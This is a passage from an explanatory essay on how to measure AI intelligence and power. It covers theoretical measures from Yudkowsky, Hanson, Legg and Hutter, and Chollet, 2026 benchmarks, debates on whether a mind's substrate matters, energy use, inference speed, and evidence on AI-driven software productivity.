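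The risk from an AI depends on its power, because an AI with little ability to steer the future can't do much harm. Yudkowsky argues that the idea of a powerful optimisation process is all one needs to discuss an AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale. A machine that wiped out humanity would do the same harm even if it were mechanical and "not really intelligent". Efficiency still matters for forecasting, since a system that is weak only because it runs on a small computer could become dangerous once someone moves it to a large one.

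### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson objected that simply dividing by "the resources used" makes little sense. He wanted a production function, which describes how a system's output on a task depends on each of its inputs and features. A farm's harvest, for example, depends on land, labour and fertiliser. The partial derivative with respect to fertiliser is the rate at which the harvest grows as the farmer adds fertiliser and changes nothing else. This rate usually depends on how much fertiliser is already on the field. A single figure for "harvest per resource" would not show the effect of each input or how that effect changes.

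Yudkowsky replied by asking how anyone would measure the output. Economists usually deal with goods that can replace one another, such as tonnes of wheat, and they can compare different goods by their market prices. But a mind may produce information, such as a hypothesis or the design of a new drug. Two copies of the same file are worth about as much as one, so every useful piece of information is unique. Relying on prices leaves the valuation to hedge funds and other traders, and if a society's traders judge value badly, its prices will be poor measures too. Prices also cannot measure the intelligence of a whole economy, because a more powerful system might value the same resources quite differently.

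Hanson answered that his main point would hold even if one measured output in bits, as Yudkowsky wanted. A production function leaves out some details, but he thought it was far closer to reality than dividing output by resources.

Yudkowsky then conceded that his division was "a very naive method". In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* he imagines one mind that achieves 40 bits of optimisation with a trillion operations and another that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both minds have the same ratio of bits to operations, but the second is probably much better designed. Random guessing would take about a trillion tries to reach 40 bits, so if each guess takes one operation, the first mind does no better than chance. Reaching 80 bits by chance would take about a trillion trillion guesses.

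He also asked whether a partial derivative was less naive, since it too divides output by a resource, only in small amounts. It is less naive because it lets the rate change as the resource grows. For example, a program that guesses at random and keeps its best result scores about 11 bits on average with 1,000 guesses and about 21 with a million. Its bits per guess fall by a factor of about 500, so the larger run would be far less intelligent by Yudkowsky's ratio, although the program is the same. A production function describes both runs with one curve, on which each doubling of the guesses adds about one bit.

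Yudkowsky was willing to accept a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it performs better with the same resources. This is reasonable, but it leaves many pairs unranked, including a human brain and a data centre that outperforms it using far more electricity. Hanson's approach also has a gap. He admitted that it is hard to group very different tasks and inputs together, and to say which inputs or features count as the system's "intelligence". He was right about the division, but neither of them produced a measure that anyone could apply to minds in general.

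One reader of the exchange suggested that scalability might be part of what the participants were looking for. A person with ten times as much memory might do only slightly better or be overwhelmed. Another mind might use every extra unit of memory to get better results. In Hanson's terms, the second mind has a steeper curve, and that may matter more than which mind performs better today.

### Where does the agent end?

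Measuring optimisation power also requires deciding what counts as part of the agent. Participants in *How to measure optimisation power* argued about exhaustive search, which tries every possibility. One complained that it would get the highest possible score if resources didn't count. Another replied that an AI facing destruction within a year would achieve nothing with such a slow method, so its score would be zero. The dispute eased once they assigned the score to a particular combination of agent, code, hardware and available power, rather than to an algorithm alone.

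A commenter on *mathematical measures of optimization power* suggested drawing the boundary more tightly, around the brain or the computer. The baseline would then be what happened if random noise replaced its outgoing signals. Being unable to raise an arm would not lower a paralysed person's score, because no signal from the brain could have moved the arm. For the same reason, a man would not become less intelligent by being locked in a prison cell. Another commenter pointed out that if the paralysis comes from damage to the brain itself, the signals that would have moved the arm are missing and the person's score falls, although the two disabilities may look identical to an onlooker.

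This line separates intelligence from physical freedom, but it doesn't show that the fool is unintelligent. He knows the code, and random signals from his brain would almost never type it correctly, so he still gets credit for opening the account. His poor performance at everything else shows that he is a fool.

### An average over all possible environments

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter turned this idea into a formula in *Universal Intelligence* (2007):

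Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

Here π is the agent, or more exactly its rule for choosing an action after each series of observations and rewards. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward is at most 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The sum Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

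The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1 in 1,024, while one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about 1 in a million. An agent therefore scores well by succeeding in many fairly simple environments, which may each require different behaviour.

Knowing the code hardly affects the fool's total under this formula. A program for a world in which that particular code unlocks a fortune has to contain the code, which adds about 27 bits to the program's length and reduces its weight by a factor of about a hundred million. The code helps him in very few other worlds.

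Legg and Hutter's formula does not account for how much computation an agent uses, so if faster processors help a machine choose better actions, its universal intelligence rises. A hardware upgrade can therefore make a machine more intelligent by Legg and Hutter's definition and less intelligent by Yudkowsky's. Muehlhauser and Helm also pointed out that the formula covers only agents that seek rewards, whereas an agent may have goals about the state of the world itself, and that it places the agent outside the environment, as if its thinking used no physical resources.

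Nobody can calculate the sum exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. The sum also depends on the choice of reference machine, the idealised computer used to measure the length of programs. Changing the machine is like changing the programming language. It alters each length by no more than the size of a translator between the two languages, but that is enough to change the ranking of agents. A difference of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. If the chosen machine had a very short command for chess, agents that play chess well would get very high scores.

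Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that, for any agent a computer could run, some choice of reference machine brings the agent's score arbitrarily close to the maximum. The formula is still a good statement of what general ability means, but the score depends on an arbitrary choice of machine, much as Yudkowsky's bits depend on the baseline.

### How quickly does it learn?

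In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, a software engineer, defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at new tasks. He objected to measuring it by skill itself, because a developer can give a system almost any level of skill at a known task by supplying enough training data or by building the solution into the program. The resulting system may be excellent at that task and unable to learn another.

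Stripped of its weights and averages, his measure gives a system credit for each task in proportion to

generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system knows about the task at the start, and experience is the information it gets while learning. Generalisation difficulty is high when the final test requires much that the training did not supply. Chollet then averages over a stated range of tasks, weighting each one by how much it matters and how much skill it requires. If two programs become equally good at a new game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million, the first is far more intelligent. The fool gets almost no credit for opening the account, because someone gave him the whole solution in advance.

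Chollet's measure is a ratio like Yudkowsky's, but the resource in the denominator is information. He deliberately left out computing time and energy, so a machine that needed a data centre to learn from ten examples could score very highly. His quantities also cannot be calculated exactly, for the same reason as Legg and Hutter's.

### What researchers measure in 2026

Practical measures of AI are closer to optimisation power on selected tasks than to any of these definitions of intelligence. For example, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports time horizons. Its researchers record how long skilled people need for a range of tasks, mostly in software, and see which tasks a model completes. They fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people need. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the model succeeds half the time. It does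 not measure how long the model takes.

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a time horizon of 214 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. By May 2026, METR had estimated a horizon of 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that METR's tasks could not reliably measure horizons beyond 16 hours.

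The horizon is much shorter at an 80% success rate than at 50%. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, made in late 2025 with an older set of tasks, were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. The lower figure is more relevant to anyone who has to rely on the result without checking it. Neither figure includes the cost of running the model or covers work whose success is hard to score, such as managing people or judging which problem is worth solving.

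The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into its Capabilities Index. Epoch estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so that it can compare models that took different tests. GPT-5 scores 150 on the index, and Epoch put GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, at 167 in September 2026. The zero and the unit of this scale are arbitrary, as they are for utility, so we cannot say that Astra is 11% more capable. The index reflects only the abilities that the benchmarks test, and it leaves out the resources each model used to get its results.

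ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, comes closest to testing how efficiently a system learns. It puts a system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends partly on how many actions the system needs compared with people. People can solve all the environments, but when the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the highest score among leading models was under 1%.

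In September the ARC Prize Foundation reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came from the harness, the software that passes observations to a model, manages what stays in its context and carries out its actions. The foundation got the lower score with its standard harness, which doesn't depend on the model's provider, and the higher one with a harness that included context-management features designed by OpenAI. It treats 62.7% as the figure for comparing models on equal terms.

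Both scores are correct, but they belong to different systems. The first is the one to use for comparing models given the same support. The second matters more to someone worried about power, because anyone who deploys Astra can give it the better harness. Neither score accounts for what the model learned in training, which Chollet's formula would put in the denominator.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) started from human psychology instead. In *A Definition of AGI*, they define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities, including knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, vision and speed, from a leading theory of human intelligence and weighted them equally. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. The scores varied widely between abilities. GPT-5 did well in mathematics but got nothing for storing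 new long-term memories, a weakness that a single average would hide.

This definition is easy to understand, but it has a weakness that Yudkowsky had warned about in 2008. He compared using IQ tests for machines to designing an aeroplane with a "Fly-Q" test based on the average pigeon. A test based on human abilities can show where a machine falls short of people, but it reveals little about how far the machine exceeds them. If a system already has full marks for speed, thinking a thousand times faster could make it much more powerful without changing its score.

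## Does it matter what a mind is made of?

None of the measures discussed so far depends on what an agent is made of. One could apply Yudkowsky's bits, Legg and Hutter's formula or METR's time horizon without knowing whether the agent runs on neurons or silicon chips, or whether it feels anything.

The functional framing means judging a mind by what it can do, whatever it is made of. To predict what a system will achieve, one needs to know its inputs, its outputs and how its internal organisation turns the first into the second. Its substrate, the physical material that carries out the computation, matters only if it affects these things. The framing leaves open whether the system is conscious or "really" understands anything.

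In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) uses this framing to examine a three-step argument. First, people will build an AI at least as intelligent as an average human. Second, that will soon lead to an AI more intelligent than any human. Third, that will soon lead to an AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Each step assumes that no disaster or deliberate decision prevents it. Chalmers accepts the first step partly because the brain appears to be a machine, and if engineers could emulate it closely enough, the emulation would behave much as a person does.

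Some critics deny that a computer could reproduce what the brain does. The physicist Roger Penrose, for example, thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can capture. Chalmers replies that the argument doesn't require the AI to be an ordinary computer, since engineers might build a device that uses the same quantum processes. But a machine that depended on delicate quantum processes might be no easier to copy than a brain, so it might lack one of the supposed advantages of artificial minds. Chalmers's reply also doesn't answer the objection that something non-physical helps to steer the brain. He sees little evidence for this, though he doesn't consider the matter settled.

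Other critics, including the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block, say that an emulation could behave exactly like a person and still have no mind. Chalmers disagrees, but his argument doesn't depend on who is right, because for its purposes he defines intelligence as behaviour, meaning the physical outputs a system produces. Systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

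He also shows that the argument doesn't need a single quantity called intelligence. It could start from programming ability, assuming that better programmers can build systems that program better still, and that some other ability people care about, such as scientific reasoning, improves as programming ability does. Someone who thinks "general intelligence" is meaningless would still have to say which assumption is false to reject the argument.

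### Consciousness and understanding

The best-known objection to thinking machines comes from John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a book of rules for manipulating Chinese characters. People pass in questions, and by following the rules he passes out answers that look like a native speaker's, though he understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding, because a computer, like the man, only manipulates symbols by rules.

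Searle was arguing against "strong AI", the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. He did not object in that paper to "weak AI", which treats computers as tools for studying the mind. His thought experiment even assumes that the program is capable, since the answers have to be good for the example to work.

Searle made a stronger claim in his 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, writing that superintelligent computers rising up to kill us are "not a real danger" because they literally have no intelligence, motivation, autonomy or agency. Bill Hibbard (2014) quotes the passage in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*. This conclusion doesn't follow from the thought experiment. If the book contained rules for planning a cyberattack, the plan could work even if the man in the room didn't understand what he was writing. Searle would also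 need to show that a system without literal motivation can't keep working towards a result, but chess programs already keep working towards a win within one game.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth gives a more detailed case against conscious computers in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). He takes intelligence to be about what a system does, and, following the philosopher Thomas Nagel, calls a system conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. Seth doubts that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness. He favours biological naturalism, which he defines as the view that only living systems, though perhaps not all of them, are conscious.

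In a common argument for the opposite view, a surgeon replaces a person's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that have exactly the same inputs and outputs. The person's behaviour never changes, and it seems odd that their consciousness should fade while they continue to talk about it as before. Seth answers that such parts may be impossible to make. Neurons use nitric oxide, for example, which spreads freely through cell membranes, so the silicon parts would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to protect themselves from a build-up of damaging chemicals, so a neuron's signals may be inseparable from the work of keeping the cell alive.

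Seth adds that simulating a process doesn't always reproduce it, since a simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet. Simulating a conscious brain would make a computer conscious only if consciousness is a kind of computation, which is the point in dispute.

Bostrom and Shulman, by contrast, hold that silicon could support conscious experience as well as carbon does, and that a sufficiently accurate emulation of a human brain would be conscious. Johannes Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, considers Seth's view indispensable to a balanced science of AI consciousness, but argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. If they are not, engineers could perhaps build them into a machine. Seth himself thinks conscious AI is unlikely on current trajectories but would become more plausible if AI systems became more like brains or living things.

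What a mind is made of matters a great deal for how people ought to treat digital minds, but much less for how powerful those minds could be, because a good enough simulation of intelligent behaviour is intelligent behaviour. A computer that simulates a chess player, for example, can beat a real opponent. Seth accepts this in general, but suggests that some forms of intelligence might depend on biological processes that no digital computer can simulate well enough, and that consciousness might be useful or even necessary for others. These are claims about capability, so we can test them by looking for tasks at which machines continue to fail. The functional framing doesn't rule out such tasks.

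### Does intelligence need a body?

Other critics think it is a mistake to look for intelligence inside the head. "4E" cognitive science describes the mind as embodied, embedded, enactive and extended, roughly meaning that thinking happens through the interaction of a brain, a body and their surroundings. Someone learning to use a hammer adjusts each blow according to how the last one felt. A language model trained on descriptions of hammering has had no practice at making these adjustments.

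A related objection, from the writer Kevin Kelly, is that although another substrate could in principle emulate human thought, only a biological brain can do it efficiently. The blog post *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* accepts that people may always do human-style reasoning more efficiently than silicon does. But it argues that a machine doesn't have to think like a person to be dangerous, only to predict and influence the world better than people can. According to the post, there is no apparent theoretical or practical reason why silicon couldn't carry out the necessary computations.

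The reply is right that danger doesn't depend on a human style of thought. But the reply doesn't show that a machine could learn everything it needed without a body, since the lack of a known obstacle is weaker evidence than a working system. The post also accepts that the physical world is slow. Getting and refining raw materials might be the main limit on a young AI trying to improve itself.

The embodiment objection is mostly about how a mind is connected to the world, not what it is made of. A robot has a body and a silicon brain. A language model that can run commands on a computer can also see the results and try again. This gives it much the same contact with software work or bank transfers as a human employee has, but almost none with nursing or mending a roof. The objection is therefore a good reason to expect uneven abilities, with physical skills arriving later, but it doesn't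 rule out great power in the many activities that people already do through computers.

### Could a person run any program by hand?

David Deutsch, a physicist who helped found quantum computing, argues in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) that human brains can think anything that an AGI can, limited only by speed and memory. He therefore rejects the idea that machines could ever be to humans as humans are to insects. He reasons that all thinking is a form of computation, and that any computer with a universal set of basic operations can emulate any other. With enough time, pencils and paper, a person could work through any program by hand.

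Universality also supports the functional framing. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, Deutsch concludes that AGI must be possible because brains are physical objects, and a computer can in principle emulate whatever physical objects do, in as much detail as one likes. If he is right, neither people nor machines have an ability that the other could never acquire.

A person could in principle do a language model's calculations by hand, but they would take far too long. A model performs roughly two operations for each weight it uses in producing a token, so a large model that uses 500 billion weights needs about a trillion operations per token. A person who did one operation a second, without ever sleeping, would need about 30,000 years to produce a single token and nearly 13 million years to produce an answer of 400 tokens. Copying out the weights first, at one a second, would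 take another 16,000 years.

Deutsch accepts that speed matters. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, he agrees that people couldn't solve some problems within the age of the universe, such as finding the shortest route through a very large number of cities. But he argues that if someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use it to make their own thinking just as fast.

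The weakest part of Deutsch's argument seems to be the idea that human speed and memory can be expanded so easily, which Patel doubted. Someone who gives a problem to a faster computer gets the answer sooner but doesn't think any faster. To keep up in Deutsch's sense, they would need hardware that sped up their own thoughts, and nobody yet knows how to build it. Until someone does, the faster thinking happens in the machine, and people have to decide how much of it to trust.

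A participant in the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* objected that only a machine with infinite memory is truly universal. Limited memory restricts the theories a mind can hold, so a large enough difference in the amount of memory becomes a difference in quality. AIs have finite memory too, though their limit may be higher. In the same discussion, someone pointed out that if a person needs a pencil to work something out, the understanding belongs to the person and the pencil together. The man in Searle's Chinese room is in a similar position, since someone who spent 13 million years calculating a language model's answer in Chinese might still be unable to read it.

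Universality is a fair reply to the claim that a superintelligence would have thoughts no human could ever follow. But we can infer little from it about optimisation power, because most goals have deadlines. For example, a chess player who needs a million years to find the winning move will lose the game.

### Mortal and immortal computation

The substrate still affects how fast a mind can think, how much energy it uses and whether anyone can copy it. The last two are closely related, according to Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern neural networks possible.

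Engineers designed digital computers to follow instructions exactly. Hinton (2023) explains in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that this takes a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing. In return, physically different machines can run exactly the same model. He calls the model immortal because its weights, or connection strengths, do not depend on any particular chip. In a 2025 lecture at the University of Bristol, he said that digital minds can survive the total destruction of their hardware as long as the weights are stored somewhere. Someone still has to keep the files and own a machine with enough memory to run them.

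The alternative is analogue hardware, which computes with continuously varying quantities such as voltages, instead of ones and zeros. No two analogue devices are quite the same. A system that learned what to do, instead of following a program, could take advantage of the quirks of its own device and use very little power. But what it learned would work only on that device and would be lost when the device failed. Hinton calls this mortal computation, and the brain is his model for it.

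Seth describes an experiment by Adrian Thompson that shows how this can happen. Thompson used random variation and selection to configure computer chips for various tasks. Some of the circuits worked only because of where their components lay in relation to the chip's power supply. Others depended on the temperature of the room, and Thompson tried to remove this dependence by evolving the circuits in fridges set to different temperatures. Copying a circuit's diagram to another chip would not necessarily have reproduced its function.

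A mortal system can pass on its knowledge only by teaching, with a younger device learning to imitate the older one's outputs. Hinton describes this as slow and painful. He believes that identical digital models can share what they learn far more efficiently than people can. Digital models can also use backpropagation, which calculates how each weight contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. Hinton says it scales much better than any learning procedure yet found for analogue hardware.

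Seth uses mortal computation in an argument about consciousness. Keeping every one a one and every zero a zero takes constant error correction, which uses energy. Brains run on too little energy to be doing this, so if they compute at all, their computations probably can't be separated from the tissue that performs them. The argument is plausible, but it rests on a general point about energy, and nobody has measured how much of a person's thinking depends on the quirks of individual neurons.

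If Seth is right, the claimed advantages are most in doubt for uploads. Copying a human mind would require copying much of its biology too, and the result might be inaccurate or extremely expensive to run. AI systems trained on digital hardware from the start don't have this problem. Sotala and Bostrom often discussed uploads and artificial intelligences together, but it is much safer to assume that artificial intelligences would be easy to copy than that uploads would be.

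### Twenty watts

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. Nvidia's H100, a processor widely used for AI since 2022, can draw 700 watts, as much as 35 brains. Nvidia's newer GB200 NVL72 system puts 72 processors in one rack and draws around 120 kilowatts, as much as 6,000 brains. A 100-megawatt data centre would draw as much power as five million brains.

Training a large model also takes far more energy than a brain uses while a person grows up and learns. Over the first thirty years of life, a brain running at 20 watts uses about 5 megawatt-hours. Ten thousand H100s at full power for 90 days would use about 15,000 megawatt-hours, nearly 3,000 times as much. But the developer only has to train the model once and can then run any number of copies, whereas each new person has to start learning from the beginning.

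These figures compare power but leave out how much work each side does with it. An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second in a number format often used for language models. At a trillion operations per token, that would be 1,000 tokens a second, or 0.7 joules per token. Processors usually run well below their peak when generating text, and at a tenth of it each token would take 7 joules. Someone speaking at 150 words a minute produces about 200 tokens a minute, and their brain uses about 6 joules per token. On these assumptions, the brain and the processor use roughly the same energy per token.

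This is a rough estimate. It leaves out cooling and the rest of the computer, as well as the rest of the human body, which uses several times as much power as the brain. It also treats a token from a model as equal to a token from a person, although one may be much better considered. A model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers could easily use more energy than a person who sees the answer at once. And while a person talks, the brain also spends energy on controlling the body and interpreting what the eyes see.

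An animal has to find its own fuel, so there was selection pressure to keep the brain's energy use low. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* lists energy, heat and the width of the birth canal among the possible reasons why human brains did not grow larger. A data centre also has to get rid of heat, but it can spread over many buildings and take its power from a national grid. A company willing to pay for the electricity can run a system that would need too much energy to survive as an animal. The price of electricity then mainly affects how many such systems the company can afford to run at once.

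## How much faster could an AI think, and how much would that speed achieve?

A computer's parts are much faster than a brain's. According to Bostrom's list, as AI Impacts reprints it, neurons peak at about 200 operations a second (200 Hz), while a modern microprocessor performs about 2 billion (2 GHz), ten million times as many. Signals travel along nerve fibres at 120 metres a second or less, whereas processors can communicate by light at 300 million metres a second.

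If a machine's thinking were faster than ours by as much as its components are faster than neurons, it could do a year's human thinking in about three seconds. No AI system comes close to that speed, because a tick of a processor's clock is a much smaller step than a thought, and a computer needs vastly more steps than a brain does to produce a sentence. Brains need few steps because billions of neurons work at the same time. Bostrom estimates that anything the brain does in under a second takes little more than a hundred sequential steps, and perhaps only a few dozen.

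### Millions of ticks for one token

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, it passes numbers through a stack of layers, and each layer needs the results of the one before. The processors do billions of multiplications and have to fetch the model's weights from memory. The model has its next token only after the last layer, and that token then becomes part of the input for another pass through the stack.

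DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large language model, uses 49 billion weights for each token and writes 78.1 tokens a second, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed*. At that speed, a 2 GHz processor completes about 26 million cycles per token. When a person speaks at an ordinary rate of 200 tokens a minute, a neuron has time to fire about 60 times per token. The model therefore writes about 23 times as fast as a person speaks, although its components are ten million times as fast as neurons.

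Computers get almost the full benefit of their faster components on work that a processor can do directly, such as sorting a million numbers. Bostrom notes that many important algorithms consist of long sequences of steps, which brains handle badly. A language model that can write and run a short program can use this speed, but a person with a laptop can use it too.

### Reading, speaking and writing

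According to Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a language model counted as fast enough a few years ago if it matched "human reading speed", taken as 10 tokens a second. That is about 450 words a minute, faster than most people read. The human rates in this table are rough typical values, converted at four tokens to every three words.

| Activity | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| A person typing 40 words a minute | 0.9 |
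| A person speaking 150 words a minute | 3.3 |
| A person reading 240 words a minute | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro writing | 78 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex on Cerebras chips, as advertised | 1,000 |

The last figure comes from *The Economics of LLM Inference*, which describes an offer by OpenAI and the chip maker Cerebras. The figure is a supplier's claim, so it is weaker evidence than an independent test.

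Even independent tests can make a model look faster than it seems to a user. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5* defines output speed as the tokens received per second once the model has started to answer, which leaves out the wait beforehand. Epoch AI's *GPT and Claude show different long-context latency scaling* measures that wait for two GPT-5.6 models and two Claude models, with reasoning switched off. Each extra block of input text lengthened the wait by an increasing amount for the GPT models, but by a roughly constant amount for the Claude models.

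Many models also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Suppose a model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and then a 400-token answer. At 78 tokens a second this takes 69 seconds, while a person who already knew what to say could speak the answer in two minutes. The model's advantage falls from 23-fold to less than twofold. But a person might need an hour to work out the same answer, in which case the model is far ahead. Tokens per second measure how fast a system produces text, which has no fixed relation to how fast it thinks.

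Another way to compare the two is to count information. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) discusses a survey by Zheng and Meister, who found that people type, move, perceive and memorise at similar rates, around 10 bits a second. They counted only information that changes the result of the task, such as which key a typist presses but not how hard. A fast typist hits about 10 keys a second, and English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, which gives about 10 bits a second.

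By the same reckoning, a model that writes 78 tokens a second, at about four letters each, produces around 300 bits a second. This is probably an overestimate, because much of the model's reasoning may not affect the result. The human figure also leaves out thoughts that never affect what a person does. But that figure still makes it harder to accept Deutsch's view that people could keep up by connecting themselves to faster computers. Zheng and Meister suggested, half in jest, that typing through a brain implant might end up conveying about as much per second as a phone call.

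### Why more users mean slower answers

The speed each user gets depends on how many others share the same machine. Suppose a model has 50 billion weights of one byte each, and the machine can read 3 trillion bytes a second from memory. Reading all the weights takes about 17 milliseconds, so a single user can get at most about 60 tokens a second. The calculations for one token take much less time, so the processors are idle for most of each step. To use that idle time, the machine can produce a token for each of a hundred users every time it reads the weights.

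However, the machine also has to read a stored record of each user's conversation. If each record takes up half a billion bytes, a hundred of them take as long to read as the weights. Each step then lasts about 33 milliseconds, and each user gets 30 tokens a second instead of 60. The machine produces 3,000 tokens a second in total, so each token costs about a fiftieth as much as it would with only one user.

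Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* uses the same kind of estimate, in which a step takes as long as the slower of moving data and calculating. With enough users, calculating can become the slower one, and then each additional user makes everyone wait longer. Real machines do worse than such estimates; *Inference Arithmetic*, an engineer's page that promotes a cheap service for customers who can wait, cites benchmarks in which they reached only 20–50% of their theoretical maximum output.

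A company can sell faster answers at a higher price by putting fewer users on each machine. It can also spread the weights over more chips, which read them at the same time but then have to exchange their results. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) models these limits together to find the highest speed available at each cost per token. According to Epoch AI's summary, the time per token grows with the square root of the model's size and shrinks with the cube root of memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can read their memory. A model four times as large therefore takes twice as long per token, and memory would have to be eight times as fast to make up the difference.

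### A year's work in eleven days

Software development is a good place to look for practical effects of speed, since most of the work happens on computers. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, and wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how AI agents translated 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

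Writing the code took very little of the 11 days, and the agents spent most of them getting it to work. According to Sumner's hourly log, they added nearly 800,000 lines, some of them comments, on 4 May alone, but none of that code worked yet. After sorting out how the parts depended on one another, the agents faced about 16,000 compilation errors and then hundreds of files of failing tests. At one point, a single slow search command stalled the machine's disk for minutes.

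The agents finished so early because dozens of them worked day and night, not because each one thought quickly. They wrote 690 million tokens in all. If 64 of them were running throughout, as they were at the peak, each averaged only 11 tokens a second, and together they worked almost 17,000 hours, compared with 6,000 for three engineers working 2,000 hours each.

The estimate of a year is Sumner's own, and he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model he used. But a year isn't an unusual estimate. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite that a team expects to take nine months can easily take 18. Willison (2026) checked his copy of Anthropic's programming tool in July and found it running the new version of Bun, which Bun's team had not yet put out as a regular release. The task also suited machines unusually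 well, because the agents had a working program to imitate and more than a million automatic checks to catch their mistakes. Users still ran into 19 known faults that the old version didn't have, all of which the team has fixed.

### More code, slightly more software

Gains are smaller in ordinary work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them in June 2025 to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests (sets of code changes that a developer submits for others to check). By April 2026, the monthly average per active developer had risen from 21.2 pull requests to 44.3, a factor of 2.09.

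Some of that increase may have had other causes. When the researchers compared developers who had started using AI with colleagues in the same month, their preferred estimate was a 1.46-fold increase. Developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools, so even this figure is uncertain. The company was also an especially favourable case because it did not limit how much staff could spend on AI. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending per developer on the main tool rose about twentyfold, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold.

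A pull request is only a step towards a product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each one with a similar developer from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every generation of AI tools wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code. Commits, which are saved sets of changes, rose by 180%, and the number of projects each developer worked on rose by 50%. Releases, the finished versions that users can install, rose by only 30%.

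The effect shrank again once the software reached the public. New apps became more common in most of the four marketplaces the researchers examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. The new apps may be worse, or people may need longer to discover them, and the data are consistent with both explanations. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where the gains could differ.

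### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers have long had a formula for this kind of disappointment. If a share f of a job becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, Amdahl's law gives the speedup of the whole job:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If a project takes 100 days and AI does 90 days' worth of the work a hundred times as fast, those 90 days shrink to 0.9. The other 10 remain, so the project takes 10.9 days, which is 9.2 times as fast as before. Even infinite speed on the same 90% would make the project only 10 times as fast. If AI instead did 99% of the work, but only ten times as fast, the project would also take 10.9 days. Once a machine is fast, giving it more of the work usually helps more than making it faster.

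Under Amdahl's law, a 17-fold increase in code and a 1.3-fold increase in releases would be consistent with coding having been about a quarter of the work behind a release. The comparison is loose, because lines of code measure volume, not time saved. Demirer and his co-authors used a more flexible model, in which AI output can partly replace human effort at later stages, and estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. At zero, no amount of AI output could make up for a shortage of human effort, and higher values mean that one can replace the other more easily.

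In a simple version of such a model, with equal weight on the AI's contribution X and on human effort H, output is

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If X, H and output all start at 1, and X then grows without limit while H stays the same, output rises only to the cube root of 2, or about 1.26. The exact limit would depend on the weights, but an elasticity below 1 always puts a ceiling on what faster machines can add by themselves.

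Amdahl's law assumes that people would have done the same job anyway. Sumner says Bun's team would never have spent a year on the translation, so the alternative was no translation. Speed can be much more valuable than the formula suggests when it makes a project worth starting. The share f can also change. Demirer and his co-authors expect human work to limit the speedup less if future models write code that needs less review or take over later stages, which would make today's 30% a poor guide to the future.

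### Waiting for the rest of the world

Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, examines how much faster computers could become and what would limit a very fast mind. He estimates that current computers are about five orders of magnitude below the hard limit for switching in ordinary matter, which is about 10^15 switches a second. Above that rate, the energy involved would break the chemical bonds that hold the material together.

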